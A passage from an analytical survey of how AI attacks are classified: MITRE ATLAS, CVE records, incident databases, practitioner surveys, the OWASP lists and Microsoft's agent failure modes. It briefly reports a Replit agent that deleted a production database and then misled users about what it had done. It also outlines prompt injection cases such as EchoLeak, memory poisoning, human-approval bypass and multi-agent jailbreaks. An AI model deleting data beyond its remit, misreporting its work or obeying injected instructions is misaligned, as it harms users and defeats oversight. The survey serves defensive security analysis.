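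ATLAS's layout suits attacks that combine several methods. In 2020 a Microsoft red team, employees who attack their own company to test it, targeted an internal model that approved or refused requests for cloud computing resources. The team queried the model until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. The 2019 taxonomy would list this attack under both model stealing and perturbation, while ATLAS also records the order of the two steps.

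The order matters because it shows why the team stole the model. The 2019 taxonomy lists model stealing as an attack on confidentiality, but this team stole the model to make the original give wrong answers, which is an attack on integrity. Microsoft also found, from its wider experience, that model stealing was usually preparation for evasion, and that attackers combined machine learning techniques with ordinary ones such as phishing.

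ATLAS has grown quickly, although the number of tactics has barely changed. The figures below come from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) and *Updates* (2025), and from a copy of the data file that MITRE (2026) released on 27 May. The 2026 figures for sub-techniques (variants of a technique) and case studies come from CyberDefenders.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
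|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 70 | 57 |

Other counts of the same catalogue can differ widely. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 170 techniques because it includes sub-techniques.

The number of case studies in ATLAS rose by 73% between September 2025 and May 2026. Some of that growth must come from greater effort to collect them, so it doesn't measure how much more common attacks became. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits a project that began in 2024 with more than 20 new case studies and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. The project, whose members included Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several large banks, also made it easier to submit material, and ATLAS moved to monthly releases.

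Many of the newer techniques concern agents. In September 2025 MITRE, working with the security company Zenity, added "AI agent context poisoning" to ATLAS, in which an attacker plants text in an agent's memory or in a conversation thread. It also added the theft of data through an agent's own tools, for instance by making the agent send an email. Three months later, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) still rated ATLAS "no" for coverage of multi-agent systems and tools. That rating is hard to justify for tools, though none of the September techniques is clearly about several agents working together. Cisco's own framework competes with ATLAS and is the only one the report rates "yes" in every row.

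The boundary between ATLAS and ATT&CK has also become less clear. CyberDefenders describes ATT&CK as covering attacks on computers, networks and accounts, while ATLAS adds attacks on the model. In October 2026, however, MITRE released a version of ATT&CK with new techniques that focus on AI (*Updates*, 2026). They include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese report on the release. The overlap is understandable, since an instruction injected into an office assistant is both an attack on a model and a way into a company's files. But an analyst can now record the same prompt injection in either of two MITRE catalogues.

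### Tay in four steps

The 2019 taxonomy and ATLAS both use the case of Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot. Users of the message board 4chan coordinated to send it abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. The 2019 taxonomy classifies the episode as poisoning, while ATLAS divides it into four steps, which PromptRiskDB reproduces in its entry *Tay Poisoning*.

| Tactic | What happened |
|---|---|
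| AI model access | Anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay |
| Initial access | Tay used its conversations as training data, and the attackers coordinated to exploit this |
| Persistence | The attackers kept sending offensive language, partly through a "repeat after me" command, and so skewed the data |
| Impact | Tay used the language unprompted in conversations with innocent users |

The label "poisoning" suggests only that Microsoft could have had someone review the conversations before Tay learned from them. The steps of the attack show that Microsoft could also have removed the "repeat after me" command or filtered Tay's messages before posting them.

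The tactics fit the Tay attack awkwardly, however. Initial access normally means getting into a system from outside, but Tay was open to everyone, and under the 2019 taxonomy, poisoning involves no violation of access. Persistence normally means keeping a foothold in a system, and it makes sense here only because the abusive language would stay in the training data after the attackers had left. The second and third steps also describe largely the same messages, first as initial access and then as persistence, so Bishop and Bailey's objection applies here too.

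ATLAS covers the third step with the technique *Poison Training Data*, but its definition doesn't match what happened to Tay. MITRE defines the technique as embedding a vulnerability that may be hard to detect and that a trigger activates later, which is a backdoor. Tay's new behaviour was obvious and needed no trigger. The definition also fits the indiscriminate warfarin attack badly.

Tay's developers had programmed it to repeat what users said after the command "repeat after me", so it could repeat an insult without learning anything. Only the later, unprompted insults are evidence of poisoning. Someone who saw a single offensive message without the surrounding conversation could not tell which kind it was.

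### Real attackers and researchers' demonstrations

The original matrix included a technique if Microsoft and MITRE had confirmed that it was effective against machine learning systems in production. Microsoft described the matrix as "grounded in real attacks", but a technique demonstrated by a researcher can qualify even if no criminal has ever used it.

The matrix's early *Case Studies Page* lists eleven cases, and outside attackers seem to be responsible for only three of them. One is Tay. In another, someone uploaded altered copies of malicious software to VirusTotal, a sample-sharing service for security companies. In the third, criminals hijacked the camera feed of a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system, causing losses that MITRE puts at more than $77 million. The other eight cases come from researchers or companies' own testers, who evaded a malware filter and a spam filter,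 copied commercial translation services, and, in a test MITRE itself carried out, physically attacked a face-identification system, among other things.

ATLAS labels each case study as an incident or an exercise, but people who cite the total often omit this distinction. CyberDefenders calls the 57 case studies "real attacks on real systems", although the first one it describes is an exercise by Microsoft's red team. EC-Council calls them "real-world case studies", which is more defensible because an exercise may involve real systems without a real attacker.

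This mixture of incidents and demonstrations limits what the categories can prove. A demonstration is good evidence that a technique works and so belongs in a catalogue of possible attacks, but it is poor evidence of what attackers prefer. Of the eleven early cases, the two that involved poisoning came from outsiders, while those that involved copying a model came from researchers. A security team would therefore conclude that copying models was as pressing a danger as poisoning if it counted all the cases, but not if it counted only incidents.

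In September 2025 MITRE began to record the evidence for each technique, which it calls the technique's maturity. It has three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Users of the website can now filter the matrix by these levels, which solves much of the problem. However, the levels do not measure frequency, because a single incident makes a technique "realized" and further incidents do not change the label. A broad technique is also more likely to reach the top level than a narrow one, because more incidents could count as examples of it.

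Some techniques that researchers first demonstrated have since appeared in real attacks. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the security company Mandiant responded to break-ins associated with a group called TeamPCP, which used prompt injection against coding assistants and against security scanners built on language models. A month earlier, VirusTotal had found malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, disguised as ordinary automation tools. MITRE also investigated OpenClaw incidents that winter. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that MITRE mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for techniques that attackers depended on. Blocking a step that several attacks share stops all of them, but finding such steps requires a taxonomy that allows more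 than one label per attack.

ATLAS still contains only what people submit and MITRE accepts. When the security company Trend Micro announced one of its submissions, it noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 studies since 2020. It called the case a real-world poisoning attack on a model stored in the cloud, but the supporting figures measure exposure rather than attacks. Its researchers had found more than 8,000 unprotected stores of software, 70% of which let outsiders change the contents, and 1,453 AI models that someone could have exploited. A security company gains publicity from an accepted case study, whereas a company that has lost money to an attacker may prefer to say nothing. Researchers' findings therefore probably make up a larger share of the catalogue than of actual attacks.

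### What a flaw in a model would need to get a CVE number

CVE records flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The programme began in 1999 and had about 140,000 entries by August 2020. MITRE leads it, but about 120 other organisations could also assign CVE numbers at that time. The US government's vulnerability database accepts only flaws that have a CVE number. Federal rules require agencies to fix all known vulnerabilities, and people usually take "known" to mean "in the database". Commercial scanners also rely on CVE numbers, which they look up for the installed version of each program.

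Ordinary programming errors in machine learning software already received CVE numbers. CVE-2018-10055, for example, is a memory error in TensorFlow, a toolkit for building models. Spring and colleagues, including April Galyardt and Nathan VanHoudnos from the dispute over NIST's draft, asked what would happen if flaws in the learned models themselves received numbers too.

Spring and colleagues treated the 2019 taxonomy's intentional failure modes as candidate weaknesses for CWE because the modes are not tied to one product. CWE had an entry for only one of them, the perturbation attack. That entry, CWE-1039, covers recognition systems that do not adequately detect or handle adversarial changes to their inputs. Spring and colleagues concluded that at least ten more entries had yet to be written.

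The conversion would take more than copying the names, because CWE-1039 describes what is wrong with the product, while "perturbation attack" describes what the attacker does. Membership inference could fairly easily be rewritten as a weakness in which a model reveals whether a record was in its training data. But a malicious provider is a person with bad intentions, and it is hard to say what product weakness would correspond to that. Exploiting software dependencies uses weaknesses that CWE already lists.

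Spring and colleagues used VU#425163 as their example of an individual flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, where two of them worked, had published this note in 2020 to warn that an attacker can cause arbitrary misclassifications in classifiers trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. The note had no CVE number.

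The rules for assigning vulnerability numbers seemed to favour assigning one to these attacks. Under the rules, something should be treated as a vulnerability if it violates a product's security policy, and a maximum error rate could count as such a policy. When many products share a design that can be implemented safely, each product that gets it wrong receives its own number, but if there is no safe way to implement the design, the design itself gets a single number. Arithmetic with decimal fractions can be implemented safely, because programmers know its errors and how to avoid them. Nobody knew how to train a model by gradient descent so that it resisted these attacks, so one number would have covered every system that used the method.

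Many of the CERT analysts found this unnatural. The first question under the rules is whether the product's owner accepts that there is a vulnerability, but nobody owns gradient descent. MD5, a method of computing digital fingerprints, has a CVE number for its weaknesses, but a standards body is responsible for it. Some systems also expose their models to attackers much less than others do. Several analysts thought the note described a weakness and belonged in CWE. Spring and colleagues left open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

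Severity scoring was another problem. The standard system, CVSS, scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10 by its reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues applied it to VU#425163. An attacker might automate the attack and carry it out over a network, without special privileges or help from a user, which gives the highest score for ease of attack. The attack damages integrity, and its effects can spread from the model to the car or robot that contains it. The car might crash, which damages availability. The result is 10.0, even if the attack reveals no secrets. A classifier that sorts holiday photographs would get the same score, because the score applies to the training method rather than to any particular use.

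Spring and colleagues therefore also considered giving CVE numbers to individual trained models. A trained model is a file with a version, so it is easier to regard as a product. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that stops two widely available models from detecting its wearer, and they called the imaginary record "CVE-tee". CVE-2019-8760 was arguably a precedent. It covers a flaw in Apple's Face ID that Apple said it had fixed by improving the machine learning models.

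It was unclear which file counted as the product, because other programmers had rebuilt one of the two models for several toolkits, and each version might have the same flaw. Companies seldom reveal which models their products use, so a customer could not easily find out whether a record applied. A scanner that looks for version numbers would not help much.

Fixing the flaw is harder still. A programmer can add a missing length check, but nobody could say which lines of code to change so that a model would recognise people wearing the T-shirt. In 2020 every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so in principle every released model would have had an open CVE record. An organisation whose rules require prompt fixes for known vulnerabilities could not have complied. The best advice was to change the model's surroundings. A factory could, for instance, require uniforms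 or switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt.

Assigning CVE numbers might also have changed how researchers behaved. Software companies usually expect to be told privately about a flaw and given time to fix it, while machine learning researchers publish attacks as soon as they have written them up. Researchers might stop sharing their models if a CVE record seemed to reflect badly on them. Spring and colleagues made no firm recommendation, but thought the two communities would benefit from having to talk to each other.

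CWE has since added entries for generative AI. One of them, CWE-1427, covers software that builds prompts in a way that leaves a language model unable to distinguish outside input from the developer's instructions. The entry describes this weakness, which makes prompt injection possible, as a fault in the software rather than as an attack.

CVE-2025-32711 is a vulnerability of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could email someone instructions for the assistant. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak private data. The researchers reported this to Microsoft, which fixed the service on its own servers and published the CVE record in June 2025, describing the flaw as "AI command injection".

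Most of the difficulties from 2020 did not arise here because the CVE number applied to the assistant, not to the language model inside it. The product was clearly Copilot, Microsoft clearly owned it, and customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft could close the route by which the data escaped without solving prompt injection in general. CVE records are therefore likely to be more informative about applications with an identifiable owner than about the models those applications share. The records also omit flaws that a company finds and fixes before release, and flaws that researchers sell or keep for their own attacks.

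### What incident databases leave out

Incident databases are organized around harm. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects press reports of events in which AI caused harm or could have done so, including discrimination and malfunctions. @IT's *安全なAIモデルを使っても安心できない 攻撃者が狙う「AIの外側」*, an article on a Japanese technology site, examined about 9,900 of the monitor's entries from August 2024 to August 2026. About 240 of them (roughly 2%) concerned attacks on AI systems. The monitor has no category for such attacks, so the author had to classify the entries. Only some of the 240 involved confirmed exploitation and damage, and most of those were from the second year.

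In failure mode and effects analysis terms, a press report usually describes the effect and may omit the mode or cause. In one entry, a weapons detector at a school missed a gun, which led to a legal dispute over whether the product worked as advertised. @IT treats this as an accident. If someone had deliberately hidden the gun in a way the detector could not handle, the failure would have been evasion with the same outcome. To distinguish an accident from evasion, an investigator would need the images and probably access to the model, which reporters seldom have.

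Attacks on AI may also be less likely than other attacks to reach the press. As @IT points out, a manipulated model can keep running normally and return no error, so nobody records the attack unless someone notices a wrong answer. A break-in that shuts down a hospital's computers is obvious, but the victims of membership inference may never find out about it. Incident databases therefore cover conspicuous attacks, such as the one on Tay, better than attacks on confidentiality.

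*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 cyberattacks between January 2023 and mid-November 2026 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. Most of these are detailed records of attacks that used AI rather than attacks on AI systems, so a high count is weak evidence about how common poisoning or evasion is. The database is unusually transparent about its evidence. It grades 146 cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. Its yearly totals rose from 5 in 2023 to 177 in 2026, but it warns that these count published reports, not attacks.

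Some events would count as incidents in a harm-based database but don't belong in ATLAS. Help Net Security describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to other software in less than an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions. ATLAS has a technique called "Denial of AI Service" for attacks that aim for this result, but nobody had attacked this agent.

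## Evidence from interviews, surveys and expert votes

Incident records leave out attacks that nobody noticed or reported, so researchers have also asked the people who build and defend machine learning systems which attacks they recognise and worry about. The answers are good evidence of respondents' vocabulary and priorities, but not of how often attacks happen, because people can fear an attack that nobody has tried and overlook one that is under way.

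### Interviews and surveys from 2020 to 2022

These studies are now mostly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT and do not cover prompt injection. In the earliest, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security. Only five organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

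The interviewers went through the eleven intentional modes of the 2019 taxonomy and asked which would affect the organisation most. Ten answers named poisoning, six model stealing, four model inversion, four backdoors, three membership inference and two perturbation. Nobody chose any of the other five. (The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack.)

Because the modes overlap, this ranking is less informative than it looks. Backdoors received four votes and supply-chain attacks none, but a company worried about a tampered model could reasonably have picked either. If the backdoor votes counted as poisoning, poisoning would have nearly half the total.

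Familiarity and the choice of organisations also affected the votes. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues suspected that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, which a financial technology company mentioned by name. Physical adversarial examples interested the interviewees but got no votes, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones. One security analyst, whose main worries were phishing and malware, thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

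The 2020 study included no start-ups, but *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 interviews at European start-ups, in which the researchers also asked participants to draw. Most participants did not understand the subject well enough to secure a working system. They also did not clearly separate attacks on machine learning from other security threats, and "the boundaries between the corresponding threats were often unclear", as quoted in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026). A 2021 study by Boenisch and colleagues likewise found low awareness of security among machine learning practitioners. Its sample size is uncertain because later papers give it as either 83 or 72.

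*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of the period, with 139 practitioners surveyed. Before naming any attack, the survey asked participants to describe the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI. Two researchers then sorted the answers by topic, and an answer could count under more than one topic.

| Concern | Times mentioned |
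|---|---|
| Data, such as leaks or the handling of sensitive records | 52 |
| Ordinary security, such as access control | 35 |
| Attacks on machine learning | 21 |
| Organisational problems, such as convincing managers of the risks | 20 |
| Privacy | 16 |
| Machine learning problems without an attacker | 10 |

Participants named poisoning seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once. The largest group of answers is the hardest to classify, because nearly every attack on a model works through data. Someone who writes only "data security" might mean a stolen database, poisoned training data or membership inference.

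Grosse and colleagues also asked whether anyone had circumvented the participants' AI systems, and 24 people said yes. Only five described attacks on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as botnets, and nine gave too little detail to tell. Even these five are doubtful. Two were errors by self-driving cars that the participants did not think were intentional. In the clearest case of poisoning, staff who labelled training data feared that automation would take their jobs, and either worked slowly or sabotaged the labels. Only the sabotage clearly counts as poisoning, because working slowly does not corrupt the data.

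Later in the survey, participants read short descriptions of attacks that did not name them, and explained why each attack did or did not matter to them. Some misunderstood the attacks. Five people dismissed evasion because of the quality of their training data, but evasion does not alter training data. Another answered the question on membership inference by describing users who tested comments to learn what would get past a spam filter, which is preparation for evasion. The most common reason for worrying about membership inference, given 21 times, was a data breach. This resembles what Microsoft and Berkman Klein had heard when they consulted developers and lawyers about the 2019 taxonomy.

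Participants also did not clearly distinguish attacks from accidents. Six thought evasion mattered but did not consider it a security problem, and one suggested it might be overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. Another reported "something kind of like a poisoning attack". A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. Nobody had attacked the model, but the effect was the same as that of indiscriminate poisoning.

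Two checks in the survey help show how reliable its results are. Grosse and colleagues included an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training. Participants rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. The researchers also measured how consistently they had sorted participants' reasons for concern, using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. After four rounds of discussion, their scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.79, depending on the attack. This check did not cover how consistently types of attack can be sorted.

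Even the researchers mixed up their terms. Grosse and colleagues write that the 2020 study distinguished model stealing from model extraction, and that they merged the two to avoid confusing participants. But the 2020 list has no entry for model extraction, which is another name for model stealing. Grosse and colleagues probably meant model inversion.

### What newer studies confirm

Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and separately tested two training exercises on 15 students. They published the paper in 2026 but recruited some of the professionals at a 2023 conference, so it is a weak guide to current opinion. They asked the eight participants who had worked with neural networks which attack most likely described the danger they faced. Five chose poisoning, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering of the model. Poisoning came first again, but eight people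 are too few to confirm a ranking.

The professionals' examples were as mixed as those in the earlier studies. Five had found vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, and the problems participants raised included access to private information, reverse engineering of embedded devices, and evasion of a defensive system. Participants also rated the six threats in the STRIDE checklist, and were most concerned about information disclosure and tampering and least concerned about denial of service and elevation of privilege. Microsoft's threat-modelling guide compares perturbation attacks to those last two threats, so the comparison may not persuade people like these that evasion is urgent.

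In the earlier survey, Grosse and colleagues found that people who knew more about machine learning worried more about evasion and membership inference. In the 2026 study, people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, but people with a background in machine learning were not. That study had only 12 participants, so the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, security staff and model developers would vote for different lists.

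The students answered different questions, so the study can't show whether industry and academia classify attacks differently. In one exercise, they fed a bakery's chatbot false data until it mistook one product for another. Nearly all had taken part in security competitions before, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning from them. After the exercises, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated.

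More recent interviews with staff of security operations centres, who watch for and respond to attacks, suggest that the vocabulary has still not spread far. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) first let participants describe the challenges of using language models in their own words. The researchers then presented and defined five risks specific to these models, because security experts might not have them in mind. One of the five was model drift, in which performance gets worse over time. Drift can happen without an attacker, so this list, too, combined attacks and accidents.

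### How OWASP chooses ten risks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for its list of the ten most critical risks to web applications. Its lists for AI are classifications based on expert opinion. Steve Wilson, who started the first one, recalls in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that in the spring of 2023 there was little organised research on the security of large language models (LLMs). He collected what he found, summarised it with ChatGPT, gave the chatbot some entries from the web list, and asked it for a draft in a similar format. So the project had a ten-entry format before its experts had proposed any entries.

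Nearly 500 people then joined the OWASP project, and more than 125 of them contributed actively. According to OWASP, they spent a month proposing vulnerabilities, wrote up 43, and cut the list to ten over several rounds of voting. Smaller teams worked on each entry and released it for public review. In Security Boulevard's *A Rundown of the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* (2023), one contributor counted six new vulnerabilities and four carried over from the original web list. Preparations for the second edition included a survey of experts about emerging risks that, Wilson told Malware News, "may not be showing up in our data".

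The table gives each category's rank in the three main editions, with its earlier name where OWASP changed it.

| Category in 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 (training data poisoning) | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 (model denial of service) and 10 (model theft) | 10 | 6 |
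| Misinformation | 9 (overreliance) | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 (system prompt leakage) | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 (insecure output handling) | 5 | 10 |
| No separate entry | 7 (insecure plugin design) | – | – |

Some of these changes reflect developments in the technology. For example, many applications store documents as vectors and embeddings, a numerical form that a model can search, and attackers can plant text there. Other changes alter the principle of classification. The CIA triad would separate denial of service, which damages availability, from model theft, which damages confidentiality. "Unbounded consumption" combines them because both can exploit an application that accepts unlimited queries, and a quota helps against both. The change from "overreliance" to "misinformation" shifts the focus from the user's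 mistake to the output that the user should not have trusted.

The fixed length adds to the instability, since a new risk can enter only if an old one leaves or merges with another. It also makes the ranks hard to compare over time. Improper output handling, in which an application passes a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from fifth place to tenth in 2026. But OWASP widened the category in the same edition, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), adding cases such as output that sends hidden commands to a programmer's terminal. The fall therefore does not show that the problem has shrunk.

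The categories also depend little on intent. Users may cause sensitive information disclosure by accidentally entering private data that the application later reveals to someone else. Excessive agency, where a model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, covers damage from an ambiguous request as well as from a manipulated one. A developer can reduce either kind of damage by removing a permission, without knowing whether an adversary is involved. This makes the list practical for prevention but less useful for counting attacks.

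### Votes checked against records

For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared the experts' vote with incident records for the first time. ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed Wilson, reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. The project then built software classifiers to sort the incidents, and 6,639 of them, or 86%, had enough detail to be sorted. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the records for one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one unusual year to override the experts.

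The experts' ranking differed most from the records on prompt injection and misinformation. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on the records alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the records.

The weights alone do not explain how prompt injection stayed in first place. If OWASP had averaged ranks, a risk that came first in the vote and eleventh in the records would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came second in both would score 2 and rank above it. Sensitive information disclosure was apparently such a risk, since Invicti reports that the vote and the records fully agreed on it. OWASP must therefore have used a more precise measure than ranks, such as the share of votes, or allowed some judgement.

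Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as explaining the low count by saying that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom used prompt injection. It is impossible to tell from the records which explanation is right without some measure of how many attempts failed.

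The categories could also lower the count for prompt injection, because they mix attack methods like this one with results like sensitive information disclosure. If a classifier gave each record a single label, it could have counted a hidden instruction that made an assistant leak a user's mail only as disclosure. Misinformation is easier to identify, because a wrong answer is easy to see in a report of harm, whatever caused it. Experts voting on security risks may also not consider an unintentional error a security matter.

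Vulnerability databases include unexploited flaws, so the 7,714 records do not measure how often attackers strike. OWASP (2026) uses the word "incidents" loosely when its announcement describes them as "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". The records are still a useful check on the vote because they show which kinds of problem people find and report.

### The list for agents

OWASP published a separate list for AI agents in December 2025, crediting more than 100 contributors and more than a year of work (OWASP, 2025). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe a public draft, thousands of comments and an expert review board. The board included Apostol Vassilev of NIST, two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco. NIST, Microsoft and Cisco have their own taxonomies, so agreement between those taxonomies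 and OWASP's list is not independent evidence that the categories are right.

The ten entries are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give real exploits or incidents as examples of most entries.

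Editors can remove a category without any new evidence about the risk. An earlier framework for agents, Precize's *Agentic AI Top10 Vulnerability*, dropped the exploitation of hallucinations because it partly overlapped with the LLM list. Its editors also planned to merge knowledge-base poisoning into an entry on memory, and resource exhaustion into one on how far damage spreads.

OWASP took time to settle on names for the entries in its own list. Sotiropoulos (2026), *Agentic Security*, a slide presentation from January, lists the first entry as both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack", and the sixth as both "Memory & Context Injection" and "Memory & Context Poisoning". One slide is marked as a release candidate, so some of these names may be left over from the draft.

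The choice between "injection" and "poisoning" matters because the older taxonomies reserve "poisoning" for attacks on training, and an attacker who plants a false fact in an agent's memory does not change the model's parameters. But Sotiropoulos points out that developers increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of further training, which brings the risks of training into everyday use. On that view, "poisoning" is the better word because the planted fact can influence the agent weeks later, as corrupted training data would.

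The "rogue agents" category combines failures that the 2019 taxonomy would separate. Sotiropoulos defines it as compromised or malicious agents that depart from their intended goals, and lists both repeated injections and gradual drift among the causes. The example is a coding agent on the Replit platform that, without any outside attack, deleted a production database during a task it had invented and then gave misleading answers about what it had done.

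In 2026 OWASP distinguished its two lists by the model's role. The LLM list covers a model that is a component of an application, and the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools and a memory. Many products fit both descriptions. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as their example of agent goal hijack. In the LLM list, an analyst could classify the same flaw as prompt injection, based on the method, or as sensitive information disclosure, based on the result.

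## Evidence from red-team tests of AI agents

OWASP's lists depend mostly on what experts expect to go wrong. A red team can check those expectations by attacking a working system. Microsoft's AI red team published a failure-mode taxonomy for AI agents in April 2025 and updated it in June 2026. The original drew on interviews, threat models and some testing, while the update also draws on a year of attacks on agents already in use.

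### The 27 failure modes of version 1

For *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's red team interviewed outside developers of agents and consulted groups across the company. It also tried to make existing agents fail, reviewed code and threat models, and read research on possible future designs. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the first author of the 2019 taxonomy, co-wrote the paper.

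It is unclear how much of version 1 came from testing. When Microsoft announced it, the company listed its red team's attacks on its own agents as the first of three sources. A year later, in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the red team called version 1 "largely forward-looking". Bryan and colleagues illustrate each failure mode with a made-up scenario and don't say whether they saw the failure in a test, heard about it in an interview or worked it out from a threat model.

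Microsoft describes its taxonomy as a failure mode and effects analysis, and lists effects separately from modes. But it publishes no scores for severity, occurrence or detectability, so readers cannot calculate which modes to deal with first. It gives some guidance in words, calling indirect prompt injection (XPIA, in Microsoft's terms) "potentially the most significant" mode because agents read so much outside content and an injected instruction can lead to other failures.

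The taxonomy classifies failure modes by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are novel or existing. Novel modes are those nobody had observed in generative AI systems without agents, and existing modes are those that agents make more likely or more harmful.

| | Novel | Existing |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 6 modes: agent compromise, agent injection, agent impersonation, agent flow manipulation, agent provisioning poisoning, multi-agent jailbreaks | 10 modes: XPIA, memory poisoning and theft, human-in-the-loop bypass, targeted knowledge base poisoning, excessive agency, insufficient isolation, incorrect permissions, function compromise, loss of data provenance, resource exhaustion |
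| Safety | 4 modes: harmful content in messages between agents, harms of allocation among users, organisational knowledge loss, prioritisation leading to user safety issues | 7 modes: hallucinations, misinterpretation of instructions, bias amplification, parasocial relationships, user impersonation, insufficient transparency and accountability, insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent |

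Bryan and colleagues expect all six novel security failure modes to occur in systems where several agents work together. In agent compromise, an attacker gives an existing agent new instructions or replaces its model with one they control. In agent injection, the attacker adds one or more malicious agents. For example, ten new agents that always vote the same way could control a system that decides by consensus. Agent impersonation means adding an agent that the others treat as an existing one. Provisioning poisoning corrupts the process that creates new agents, and flow manipulation makes the system skip, add or reorder steps. In a multi-agent jailbreak, the harmful prompt forms only as agents pass text to one another, so a filter for known jailbreaks may miss it.

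These modes overlap a good deal. An impersonator is also an injected agent, the main result of a multi-agent jailbreak is agent compromise, and a compromised agent can manipulate the flow. Their effects don't distinguish them either, because Bryan and colleagues list the same six for each of these modes.

The existing security modes include memory poisoning, in which someone plants content, usually instructions, that an agent stores and later acts on. The grid also lists memory theft, but the detailed entry describes only poisoning. Two other existing security modes are human-in-the-loop bypass, which defeats a step at which a person must approve an action, and targeted knowledge base poisoning, which corrupts the documents an agent consults for a particular job. In the example of knowledge base poisoning, an employee adds flattering feedback about themselves to the files an agent uses to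 write performance reviews.

Some failure modes that Bryan and colleagues call novel are close to risks in earlier lists. In one scenario for "prioritisation leading to user safety issues", an agent that adds entries to a database runs short of space and deletes all the old entries. This closely resembles the cleaning robot and the vase, the 2019 taxonomy's example of "side effects". That robot was also an agent, though not one built on a language model. Bryan and colleagues describe another novel mode, organisational knowledge loss, as a subset of overreliance, which OWASP had listed as a risk of language model applications in 2023.

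### Security failures without an attacker

The 2019 taxonomy classified failures first by whether an adversary had caused them. Bryan and colleagues instead define security and safety failures by their effects, without mentioning an adversary. A security failure results in a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, while a safety failure affects the responsible implementation of AI and typically harms users or society.

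This is an improvement for some accidents. In the scenario for loss of data provenance, agents pass documents to one another and drop the labels that mark some of them as classified. The system then shows classified material to a user who isn't allowed to see it. The security team needs to know about the leak even though nobody attacked the system. The 2019 taxonomy would have treated it as an unintentional failure and listed only "safety" as compromised.

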